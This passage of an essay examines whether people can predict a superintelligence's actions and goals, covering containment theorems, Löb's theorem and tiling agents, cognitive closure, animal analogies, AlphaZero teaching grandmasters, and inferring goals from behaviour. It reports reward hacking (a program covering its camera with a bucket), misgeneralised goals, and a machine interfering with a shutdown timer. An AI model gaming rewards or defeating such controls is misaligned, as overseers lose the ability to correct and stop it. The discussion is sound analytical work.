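So if this theorem showed that we can know nothing useful about a superintelligence, it would show the same about ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee, and that we are confident, for practical purposes, that our phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory cannot answer that question.

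The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it leaves open what we can know about a particular one. For any one program and input, either a procedure that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which, and in a particular case we may well be able to.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a fixed number of internal states. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper came out, mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine anyone had found wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved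 whether about 40 others ever stopped, though people believed they didn't. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligent machine must be even harder to inspect.

In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the old champion. The general problem remained unsolvable. The case also shows that a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze, since these machines are tiny and analyzing them took decades. Nobody had designed them to be understood, whereas a programmer can write a much larger program whose important properties are easy to prove.

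Computer scientists call such proofs formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs the whole state of the world as its input and a programming language in which one can write any program. The point about language is weak, because some programs written in such a language are easy to predict, such as one that prints a single word and stops.

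Their assumption that a superintelligence could run any program is more serious. We would then have only one machine to understand, but the halting problem would still apply to what that machine does with each input. Some facts, however, would hold whatever program it ran. If a timer cuts the power after an hour, an engineer can prove that the machine will stop by then without knowing anything about the program.

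The proof does assume that the machine cannot interfere with the timer or persuade someone else to do so. No proof about a program covers parts of the world that its author left out. It is also very hard to define harm precisely enough to prove anything about it. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone has written down perfectly reliable rules. In practice, defining harm may well be the larger obstacle, and it would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

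Their standard of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because a control strategy must allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. An inspector who ran only programs he could prove harmless would fail this standard because he would turn away some harmless ones. But he would not knowingly take a risk, and the theorem does not show that he would have to turn away everything useful.

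### A proof about intelligence itself

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove from the definition of superintelligence that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. He calls a system unpredictable if we cannot "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even when we know its final goals. His proof restates the argument about Deep Blue as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.

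Turing and Legg both reasoned from an exact definition of a program, and Legg also used an exact definition of complexity. Yampolskiy has no comparable definition of intelligence and sets no limit on the predictor's time or tools. Someone could learn the machine's decisions by running a copy of it and waiting, without becoming any smarter. The step from "same decisions" to "as smart" is therefore no more rigorous than it was in the informal version.

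The conclusion is also modest. If nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, each person will miss at least one, but there may be no single decision that everybody would miss. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the journal version of Yampolskiy's paper with a subtitle that does limit the claim to "Accurately Predicting All Actions". He also offers a rule of thumb that our surprise will be proportional to the gap in intelligence, but a superintelligence asked for the sum of two and two would presumably answer four, however large the gap.

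Yampolskiy accepts that we can do better than chance, so he does not hold the helplessness claim. He collects other writers' examples of things we might predict, including one from physics. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their exact future state is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such processes can still be predictable at a coarser level. They worked with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and built simpler ones that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the details. Their result shows that it can be possible to predict an outcome without predicting each step, and it does not depend on anyone having a goal.

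Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, but that doesn't follow. You can't predict a calculator's answer when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers unless you do the multiplication yourself. But if engineers have proved that the circuit multiplies correctly, and it is working as designed, you know the answer will be right. Perfect safety may still be impossible because parts fail and assumptions turn out to be false, but that is also true of predictable machines.

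### Trusting a successor

In a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a guarantee like the calculator's. Their agent can rewrite its own program or build a successor, and it has to decide whether the new version will be safe. The name comes from the hope that a good property will repeat from one version to the next, as tiles do across a floor. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) uses its title phrase to mean an agent's reasoning about versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

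By Vinge's principle, the agent cannot list its successor's actions and check them one at a time. It can consider them only in a general statement:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

People reason this way about their own thinking. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. He cannot know what he will think, or he would not need the minute, but he expects his thoughts to be aimed at winning.

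Suppose the agent takes an action only when it has proved, in a formal proof system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that will follow the same rule but find proofs faster. The natural argument for building it has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes will be safe.

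The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's program. The second step causes the trouble, because the agent has to prove it in T. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic. For every statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In other words, T can certify its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove the statement. If T could certify all its proofs, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove the second step. The agent can still approve any action that it has itself proved safe, but then it has to examine the successor's actions one at a time, which it wanted to avoid.

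This is an obstacle to one kind of guarantee, but greater intelligence doesn't cause it. The agent would have the same difficulty trusting an exact copy of itself, or itself tomorrow. The theorem also doesn't rule out confidence without proof. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic even though they cannot prove within arithmetic that it is reliable.

One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system. T1 is T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, which can approve one that uses T8, so the proof systems get weaker even though the machines are supposed to be improving. After ten generations the agents reach T0 and cannot approve any successor in this way.

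Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not expect real machines to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they defended proofs as the best model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor. They thought the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, failed to respect Vinge's principle.

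*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) went back to expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had not shown that agents who reason with probabilities would trust their successors. The paper defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

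In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. This makes it easy to prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour, because an unmodified agent could do anything a modified one would. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions has no future decisions to trust.

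In their better result, the agent makes each decision when the situation arises. It knows only that it will take whichever action its decision rule ranks highest, not which action that will be. The agent could modify itself now to force a particular action later, but that action could be no better than the best one available, and the agent expects its rule to find one at least as good. So it has no reason to modify itself. This respects Vinge's principle, because the agent trusts its rule without knowing what the rule will select.

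The proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent's separate decisions must not work against each other. For example, suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks its other press is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) from pressing green. When q is above 2/3, it will choose red and miss the $10 prize, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

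The theorem also assumes, less plausibly, that even if the agent doesn't know which action it will later take, its estimate of how good that action will be is at least as high as if it had already found the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the principle they set out to respect. The assumption is not always absurd, since a spectator who knew Deep Blue's record could be sure it would find the saving move without knowing what the move was. But the theorem requires the agent to be this well informed about all its own decisions.

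The 2025 paper describes its results as mathematical sketches, still far from offering practical advice. The eventual aim is to use such theorems to work out when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, but so far the theorems concern an agent's trust in its own later decisions. The paper only conjectures how to extend the results to agents with limited computing power, the agents for whom Vinge's principle matters.

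*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated set of working notes on the 2025 paper, contains a small step in that direction. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, then the most it can expect to gain from modifying itself is also ε, so the error does not grow through the proof. The agent would come to trust itself completely only if the error shrank to zero for all possible modifications at once as it learned, which the notes do not establish.

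## Are we to a greater mind as a goldfish is to us?

Vinge supported the strong version of unknowability with an analogy to animals rather than a theorem. In remarks from about 1997, which Max More reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he imagined using a time machine to bring Mark Twain and a goldfish to the present. Twain would understand the world of 1997 after a day or two of explanation, and would probably love it, while the goldfish would remain "permanently clueless" no matter how long anyone explained. Vinge thought that Twain could catch up with all technical progress so far, but that progress after the singularity would leave us as clueless as the goldfish.

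If that is right, more study would not help us. The goldfish lacks the capacity to take information in, and it does not know it is missing anything. Vinge even thought people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature.

Vinge used other animals too. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that a machine far more intelligent than us would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He told the magazine Reason that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee knows much more about its keepers than a flatworm does. Vinge gave no argument for one animal over another, so the comparison shows how wide he expected the gap to be but isn't evidence that it is that wide. He had conceded in 1998 that he had no decisive argument,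 yet he used the goldfish again in a 2008 interview, which appears in David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. In that interview, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to think that we cannot see past the singularity.

### Truths we could not grasp

Thomas Nagel offers better support than the goldfish comparison for the idea that parts of the world may be beyond our understanding. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he asks us to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, and we could translate what they say, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof. If everyone were like that, the equations would still be true, though nobody could conceive of them. Nagel then imagines higher beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of the nine-year-olds. They could truly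 say that we cannot conceive of some aspects of the world, and those aspects would still exist if the higher beings did not.

Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the theory of the electron, and it would be odd if evolution had given human minds no such limits. McGinn argued that we are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He thought this property was natural and mysterious only to minds like ours.

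Nagel's example supports the helplessness claim better than Vinge's, because Nagel's people have language and could go to school but still wouldn't understand. But Nagel and McGinn were writing about what a mind can understand, while the helplessness claim also covers what it can predict. Understanding a mind means grasping the concepts it thinks with and following its reasons. Predicting it means giving well-founded probabilities to what it will do or bring about. We can have either without the other. We understand a fair die about as well as we understand anything, but we can't predict the next throw. Nagel's people don't understand radios, but they can know that a radio will play when someone switches it on.

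Nagel imagines a philosopher among them, Realist junior, who suspects that the world has aspects his kind can never conceive. He is right, so at least one of them knows something true about how he compares with us.

Closure can still make a prediction fail when the missing concept describes something important. Suppose we gave Nagel's people some paint that glows in the dark because it contains radium. They could not work out beforehand that it would make them ill. After enough of its users fell ill, they could notice the pattern and stop using it. They would then have knowledge of outcomes without knowledge of methods, but only after some of them had died.

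### Could it explain itself to us?

In the 1998 symposium, Hanson objected that Vinge seemed to rank all creatures on one scale of intelligence and to assume that none can understand another far above it. Hanson argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Our theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a vast range of claims, and humans are general. Even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if a person explains it in enough detail. Hanson allowed that the best account of the new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to us.

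The people Nagel describes are a difficulty for Hanson's view, since they have a general language and still can't learn relativity. Hanson would have to say that they lack the capacity to follow the explanation to its end. But then we might also be unable to follow a longer explanation. When Vinge restated Hanson's view in his reply, he added that a human-level mind might understand higher levels only slowly.

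Suppose an explanation runs to a billion sentences, and a person can take in one every five seconds for eight hours a day. She would finish in about 475 years. Hanson also answered this, saying that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. A thousand readers could get through them in about six months, but each would know only a thousandth of the explanation, and somebody would have to fit the parts together. That works well for an airliner because its designers divided it into parts that people can understand separately. A greater mind may not divide so neatly. Hanson's reply also depends on having a teacher who is willing to explain and who tells the truth.

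The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. One of his arguments is that if we could not explain some part of the world, it might as well run on magic as far as we could tell. Since that part could affect the rest, we could not rely on our other explanations either. Another argument is that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If a greater mind is a physical process, a person with pencil, paper and machines could therefore carry out the same computation. Deutsch concludes that a mind could be superhuman only in speed and memory.

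The argument from magic seems too quick. Nagel's people could not explain why radios work, but that would not make their explanations of why bread goes mouldy any worse. The argument from computers has a different weakness, which is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk can follow written instructions to multiply two numbers in a notation he cannot read. Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a computation, so a universal mind could carry out that one too. Even so, "given enough time and memory" is a large qualification. If a machine performs a trillion steps a second and a person with a pencil performs one, she needs about 32,000 years to follow one second of its thought. She can hand the work to another machine, as Deutsch recommends, but she cannot follow that machine's thinking either.

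An explanation that would take 32,000 years to read is as useless to someone who has to decide by Friday as one in a language she could never learn. So although Deutsch may be right that we can in principle understand anything, Vinge may also be right that there is much we would not understand in practice.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They accuse him of using "understanding" to mean both having an answer that feels intelligible and being able to represent the true answer at all. His evidence concerns the feeling of intelligibility, but he concludes that the true theory is out of reach. Nobody can picture a curved four-dimensional space, but physicists write equations for one and use them to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. People can therefore use mathematics, instruments and each other's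 help to find out things that an unaided brain doesn't find intuitive.

This undermines McGinn's proof that we are closed to certain truths, but it does not prove that we can grasp all of them. Notation helps someone who already has some idea of what to write down, and even with it, general relativity takes a long time to learn. But someone who thinks we are helpless must show both that we will never grasp some truths and that this leaves us with nothing useful to say about the minds that do.

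### What elephants and crows know about people

Compared with animals, we are the greater minds, so we can check what they get right about us.

In the first post of the collection by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney considered insects, which are even simpler than goldfish. He granted that insects probably understand nothing and may be no more than nature's robots. He therefore thought it pointless to ask whether they understand us, and asked instead whether an insect's built-in model of the world predicts people in the respects it covers. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, the model works. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside us, often at our expense. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict the simple aspects of a greater mind's behaviour without coming anywhere near understanding its thoughts.

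But he chose only insects that had succeeded. The dodo had no fear of sailors, so its model of the world did not protect it from them. Insects also evolved their good habits over far more generations than people would have, as those that made mistakes died. Animals that learn about us within their own lifetimes are a closer comparison.

*Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues* (McComb, Shannon and colleagues, 2014) describes such a case from Amboseli National Park in Kenya. Maasai men there herd cattle and sometimes spear elephants, particularly after an elephant has killed somebody. Kamba men mostly farm and pose little threat to elephants inside the park. Maasai women and boys pose little threat either. The researchers played recorded voices to 48 elephant families and watched their reactions. Each speaker said "Look, look over there, a group of elephants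 is coming" in their own language.

Elephants were more likely to bunch together defensively and smell the air after hearing Maasai men than after hearing Kamba men, but not significantly more likely to retreat. Maasai men's voices caused more retreats and tighter bunching than the voices of Maasai women or boys. The elephants also chose a sensible response. In earlier experiments they had often advanced on a loudspeaker playing lions' roars, and a mob of elephants can drive lions off. Mobbing is less likely to work against men with spears, and the elephants approached in only one of 32 playbacks of Maasai men's voices.

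The researchers also altered some recordings to give the men's voices the pitch and resonance of women's voices, and vice versa. Human listeners rely on these features to tell the sexes apart. The elephants still reacted more strongly to the recordings that men had made, so they must have used some other cue that the researchers had not expected, perhaps how men and women deliver a sentence.

The review article *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* suggests that animals learn such distinctions by association, linking a cue to something bad that happened. An elephant can make them without knowing what a cow is worth or why a man would avenge his neighbour.

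Crows in Seattle did something similar with faces. For *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows* (2010), Marzluff, Walls and colleagues trapped wild crows while wearing a mask the birds had never seen, then released them. According to High Country News' *The crow knows your nose*, the researchers wore a caveman mask to catch seven birds on the university campus and used a Dick Cheney mask as the neutral face. Over the following months, people wearing one mask or the other walked set routes without bothering any crows. The birds scolded people in the caveman mask much more than before the trapping, even when the wearer added a hat or turned the mask upside down. Marzluff and colleagues found that crows kept recognising the dangerous face for at least 2.7 years.

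The knowledge also spread. Popular Science's *How Crows Recognize Individual Humans, Warn Others* recounts that on the first walk after the trapping, the caveman met 31 crows and three of them scolded him. The first to scold him had no leg band, so nobody had ever caught her, although she may have watched the others being caught. On a later walk that Marzluff recalled for the University of Washington's *Crows hold grudges against individual humans for up to 17 years*, 47 of the 53 crows he met scolded him. That was one memorable walk, not an average, but the team had originally trapped only seven birds there.

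The crows did not know that the face was a rubber mask, that most of its later wearers had never touched a crow, or that the man who caught them wanted only to put bands on their legs. The rule "keep away from that face" still helped them avoid capture, and scolding a harmless volunteer did them little harm. We might get by with equally crude rules about a greater mind, provided that false alarms were mostly harmless and the being kept behaving as it had before.

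That last condition may not hold. Karen McComb, who led the elephant study, told National Geographic that elephants are very good at living alongside people but cannot adapt fast enough when people do something dramatically different, such as using automatic weapons.

### The chicken that predicted too well

Bertrand Russell described the worst case in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him. One day he wrings its neck instead. The example is uncomfortable for Finney because the chicken had been right about a far cleverer being every day until then. It could predict many small things the man did but missed the most important one, that he would kill it.

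More observation of the same kind would only have made it more confident. By a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who has seen an event happen on all of n occasions, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of happening on the next. After 100 feedings the chicken would be about 99 per cent sure of breakfast, and it would never be surer than on the morning of its death.

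The rule fails for the chicken because of the clause "and knows nothing else about it." The chicken did not know why the man was feeding it. A farmer who wants eggs and a farmer who wants roast chicken both put out grain every morning. Each feeding is equally likely whichever purpose the farmer has, so a hundred feedings should not change the odds between the two.

The chicken also didn't know what had happened to other chickens. If it had seen several older birds disappear at about the same age, it would have had some reason to worry, much as the unbanded crow had reason to fear a man who had never caught her.

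Even without such evidence, a person in the chicken's place could ask, as the chicken could not, what the man was getting in return for the grain. She could think of slaughter as a possible answer without ever having seen one. Hanson found this kind of abstract thought missing in goldfish. She still wouldn't know whether her hypothesis was true, but she would know what evidence to look for, such as an axe in the shed.

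### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Vinge's goldfish could not learn anything we tried to teach it. Chess lets us test whether people can learn from a player far above them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be recovered from its network's activity. So the program's thinking, if we can call it that, partly overlaps with ours. It is harder to tell whether people can learn the part that doesn't overlap.

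Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find that part and teach it. AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play from a position. The researchers compared the line it preferred with inferior ones, recording the network's internal activity at each step. They then looked for small sets of features on which the preferred line scored higher than the inferior ones at every step, and treated each set as a candidate concept.

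Each candidate concept had to pass two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrated the concept, and had to get better at new positions that also illustrated it. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games better than its activity in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. These figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us, because many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

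The pupils were four of the best players in the world. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculated lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

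| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52, or 25 per cent, to 24 out of 51, or 47 per cent.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoked an enemy pawn into advancing to attack it, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that the pawn had advanced, which exposed the enemy king and made a queen sacrifice work several moves later that would otherwise have lost the game. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, and later solved two of four new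 ones.

Other attempts failed. One concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one because a reply seemed to let the opponent keep the extra material. Of the 13 concepts in the study, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. They had a fixed amount of time and might have learned more with longer.

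Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and the evidence would hardly support a stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and the usual calculation then gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than it seems. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. The researchers thought this second explanation less likely with grandmasters, who look for such moves all the time, but they could not rule it out. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this.

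Chess was also a favourable test case, because the grandmasters already knew the rules and AlphaZero's goal, and the researchers had picked concepts that a weaker program could learn. They chose such strong players partly because the new ideas might lie just beyond what those players could find on their own. A beginner would presumably learn very little from the same puzzles, much as one of Nagel's nine-year-olds would from a physics textbook, although the beginner could prepare by taking chess lessons.

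## How can one know what a smarter being wants?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew its goal, because DeepMind had trained it to win at chess. Somebody who met an unfamiliar mind would have to find out what it wanted, and could not infer that from its intelligence alone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means. A being with any amount of that skill could use it to count the grains of sand on a beach.

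Bostrom called this independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis. Some philosophers would object that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it. Bostrom replied that a being might be very good at choosing means to its ends but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. This reply works partly because he defined intelligence as skill at choosing means, but that definition suits the question, since we mainly want to know what a being would do if it were very good at getting its way. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and evidence can help us judge which are likely.

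Bostrom suggested three grounds for predicting a superintelligence's motives: the intentions of its makers, the motives of any humans it derives from, and the means that nearly every goal requires. He left out behavior, the evidence people use most to judge each other's motives.

### What the makers intended

At the 1998 symposium, Bostrom had argued that superintelligences would be our creations, or even ourselves, so we should be able to influence their values. The superintelligences' technology would then let them make the world fit those values. To predict the world after the singularity, one might only have to find out what the creators would value. He pictured a small number of "tracks", one for each value that influential people were likely to hold at the time. Once on a track, the world would move towards containing as much as possible of the thing valued.

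If the value were pleasure, someone would still have to calculate which arrangement of matter contained the most of it, and we might be unable to imagine what life there would be like. But it would be very useful to know that the world was going to fill up with pleasure rather than, say, park benches.

The weak step is inferring the creature's values from its creators'. In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence would get unintended values only through a serious mistake. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that wanted to turn the universe into park benches. By 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that cared only about the decimals of pi than one that cared about human welfare. He now predicted a machine's goals from its designers' only on the condition that the designers could give it a stable goal of their choosing.

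Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, but the makers of many later systems instead reward results they like, and a training process adjusts the program until it earns more reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives examples of how this can fail. In one, researchers rewarded a program for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

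Rewarding the right thing may not be enough either. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When it reached places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, the goals of opening chests and collecting keys had led to much the same behavior, just as the chicken's two possible farmers both put out grain.

Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced systems. The programs were very simple, and the wider the range of situations a system has met, the fewer mistaken goals fit them all. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that such a model, unlike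 the key collector, can tell what people mean by an instruction. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act, because answering a question about a plan is different from carrying out a task.

Designers who fail to give a system the goal they intended can still learn something about the goal it has. Pursuing its goal must have earned the key collector rewards in training, so a record of that training narrows down what the goal could be. The record helps least in situations unlike any in training, and a being far more capable than its makers could encounter many of them.

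### Human ancestry

A being that began as a human might be easier to understand. Engineers may one day scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a program, and then improve the program. Bostrom thought such a being might keep some of the person's motives, although the copying or the improvements could corrupt them.

He compared the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An evolved alien would differ from us more, but it would probably still care about things like food, injury or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent cheats and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

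However, the difference between Arendt and Hill would matter a lot if one of them were about to become the most powerful being on Earth. Ambition and revenge are human motives too, and rulers have often surprised subjects who shared their basic motives. People also change what they value. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. An enhanced human might go through many such changes without being able to foresee them, so knowing its human origins would help us predict what it wants at first more than what it wants later.

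### Inferring goals from conduct

People ordinarily predict one another by using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. You treat whatever you want to predict as a rational agent, and work out what it ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. You then expect it to do what would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics and with predicting from design, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour you set without knowing what is inside it. One of his main examples was a chess computer, whose opponent cannot follow its circuits but can ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

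We can also reason in the other direction, from what an agent does to what it wants. For two possible goals, A and B, Bayes' rule says that

odds of A against B after an act = odds before × (probability of the act under A / probability of the act under B).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose you have forgotten whether your friend is driving to the airport or the harbour, and think both equally likely. At a crossing he takes a turning that he would take with probability 0.8 if he were going to the airport and 0.2 if he were going to the harbour. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the airport. After two more turnings like that, they are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.5 per cent.

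The calculation assumes that, given the goal, the turnings are independent. If the first turning leads onto a road where he has to take the other two, you have only one piece of evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that his true goal is on your list. If he is going to a hotel beside the airport, the turnings fit that goal just as well, and you can't tell which of the two it is until he is nearly there. Finally, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 assume that he knows the way and is trying to get where he wants to go.

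Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on that last assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into conduct. The planner includes all the agent's errors and biases. The agent's policy π is what it does in every situation, so

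p(R) = π.

Even an observer who knows exactly what a being would do in every situation (its policy, π) cannot work out what it wants (its reward function, R) from π alone. For any R, there is a planner, or way of turning wants into actions, that produces π, namely one that ignores R and always produces the same behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation of a being's behavior does not help to identify what it wants. They measured simplicity as Legg did, by the length of the shortest program. Kasparov's games fit the explanation that he wanted to win and was good at it equally as well as the explanation that he wanted to lose and was very bad at it. The second explanation is hardly more complex, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. His games also fit the idea that he wanted nothing and simply made those moves, or that at each turn he wanted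 only to make the move he made.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when the agent is human, odd explanations like these last two are simpler than the sensible one, because a sensible explanation has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the strength of the effect in each case. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody has an exact definition of a sensible explanation.

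Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. One is presumably that others are fairly competent, and a superintelligence should be even more so. Assuming competence rules out the player who wants to lose but keeps failing, but not the player who wants nothing or the one who wants only to make each move he makes, since neither ever fails to get what he wants. To exclude those two, we must also assume that the agent wants some result, such as checkmate, that takes fewer words to describe than its moves do.

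The theorem doesn't rule out predicting an agent's behavior, because it assumes the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. A real observer has seen only part of the agent's behavior and uses its supposed goal to predict the rest. Those predictions may be very wrong if the observer has chosen the wrong explanation.

A smarter agent adds another difficulty, which is that we may not be able to tell which act would best serve which goal. In the car, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 came from knowing the map. Suppose you are in a strange city and only 60 per cent sure which of two roads leads to the airport and which to the harbour. The probability that your friend takes the road you have in mind is then

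0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 if he wants the airport, and

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 if he wants the harbour.

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.27. Three such turns, with a separate doubt about each, give odds of about 2 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If you have no idea which road is which, the ratio is 1 and you learn nothing. The less we understand a smarter being's methods, the less we can learn from its choices about what it wants.

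The results of a smarter being's actions may be easier to judge than the actions themselves. Arbital points out that if we can briefly describe what an agent's past actions brought about, we might infer that this was its goal and expect similar results in future. For example, a passenger who doesn't know the route can still notice that the last five trips ended at the airport and expect the next one to end there too.

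This method can mistake a side effect for a goal. For decades, makers of air conditioners damaged the ozone layer, and an observer in space might have thought they were trying to. The observer could have tested this by watching what people did once they knew about the damage. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to cut back the gases responsible, which people who wanted to destroy ozone would not have done.

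### What were the agents at Hugging Face after?

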